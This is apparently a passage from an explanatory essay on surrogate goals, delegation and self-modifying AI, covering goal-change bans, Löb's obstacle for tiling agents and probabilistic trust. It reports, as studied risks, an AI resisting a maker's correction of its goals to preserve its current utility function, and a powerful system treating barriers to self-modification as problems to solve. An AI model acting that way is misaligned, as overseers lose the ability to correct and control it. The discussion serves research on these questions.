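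A concession-equivalent policy resembles the duopoly successor that kept the owner's objective and added a duty. Alice still judges outcomes by her original goals, so she loses 9 on average with the policy and 19 without it. A second surrogate would gain her nothing, because she doesn't mind if Bob makes the sphere. She is tempted later, once Bob has made his threat and she could save 10 by refusing to pay. Her duty to respond as promised must therefore be worth more than 10 to her, and must also prevent her from passing the decision to somebody who would refuse. If both conditions hold, her objective is self-endorsing, and neither deletion nor repetition is attractive.

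### When a ban on change goes too far

Baumann credits Johannes Treutlein with the worry that if Alice makes it impossible to change her utility function, she may also block changes that would be good for reasons nobody has discovered yet. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about punishing an AI for every self-modification. Some modifications would let it compute faster without changing its behaviour much, and it may be hard to write a rule that permits only those.

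Alice could easily need to replace her platinum-sphere surrogate. Baumann mentions that advances in mining might make such spheres easy to produce. If that tripled the number of threats she received, her average loss by her original goals would rise from 9 to 27, more than the 19 she would have lost without a surrogate. She ought to choose a different surrogate, but a flat ban on changing her goals again would stop her. If she instead valued keeping her present goals at, say, 15, she would avoid ordinary repetition but still change them when the gain was larger than that. But the size of the gain is a poor guide to whether a change is good for the first delegator. In the duopoly, the tougher the agent is, the more it gains from each further handover and the more the owner loses.

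Alice could also write the adjustment into the goal from the start. Baumann proposes a fixed rule that assigns a suitable surrogate to every set of circumstances. Under a vaguer version, she would care about whatever surrogate she would choose if she could work out all the details. But Bob can't threaten a goal that nobody has identified, so he might go back to threatening her survival.

The adjustment should be part of the goal, not a plan to replace the goal later. Everitt and colleagues warn that if an AI's utility function is due to change as the AI learns about human values, a realistic agent will want to stop learning, because it judges the future by its current function. A successor scheduled to switch surrogates would have a similar reason to cancel the switch. For the same reason, it would resist a maker who wanted to correct a wrong goal, which adds to the risk of building such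 a successor.

Rules set early could block changes that would later be useful. In DiGiovanni's example, developers guard against misalignment by strictly forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, no human could approve a surrogate goal, and the AI couldn't adopt one to make later conflicts less destructive. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult humans. The exception would need care, because the AI would decide whether a change counted as a surrogate goal and whether consulting humans was really impossible.

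Developers can also restrict how one AI shapes the next. In its published guidance, Anthropic tells its Claude models that when they help develop other models, they should follow their instructions and the intentions of the people they work for, and should not try to preserve their own traits. This rule resembles the duopoly owner's veto over appointments, because someone other than the AI decides on the successor. If the AI accepts the rule as part of its own objective, the rule works like a duty and can pass to later models. Otherwise, somebody has to enforce it at every handover. Omohundro doubts that enforcement alone would work against a powerful system, because he expects such a system to treat any barrier to self-modification as a problem to solve.

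### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

A successor that would gain from another handover also needs grounds to trust the next agent. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study agents that will approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward design for such an agent runs into a difficulty in mathematical logic.

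Suppose that an AI acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. Before it hands over to a successor that will rely on its own proofs, the AI has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the AI has to prove this about the system it is using. The obstacle is Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove the statement "if P has a proof in this system, then P is true" can also prove P itself. A system that could prove this statement for every P could therefore prove any statement, including false ones.

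The AI could still approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. But that successor could approve only an agent with an even weaker system, so each agent in the chain could prove less than its maker. An AI restricted in this way might have to stop delegating even though its objective favoured another handover. The difficulty doesn't arise when the successor is a machine with a simple fixed policy, such as always making 15 units, because the maker can check in advance everything the machine will do.

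The obstacle applies to agents that insist on proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not want to modify the other when given the chance. Trust in this sense is close to self-endorsement, but it depends on which modifications are possible, and the two agents need not share an objective. They also hold that trust should not require the first agent to predict exactly what the second will do, since a powerful successor will have to work out many things for itself.

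Demski and colleagues prove that no self-modification is strictly better than staying unchanged for an updateless agent that settles its whole policy in a single calculation. They consider this only a first step, because an agent that settles everything at once hardly has a later self to trust. The proof also assumes that the agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it reasons.

Strategic delegation can violate that assumption. If the duopoly rival can read a manager's contract but can't tell what the owner has resolved to do, it will cut its output in response to the manager but not in response to her, even if she is firmly resolved to make 15 units. She then has a reason to delegate, however she reasons. The same is true of any successor whose own resolve is harder to verify than that of an agent it could appoint.
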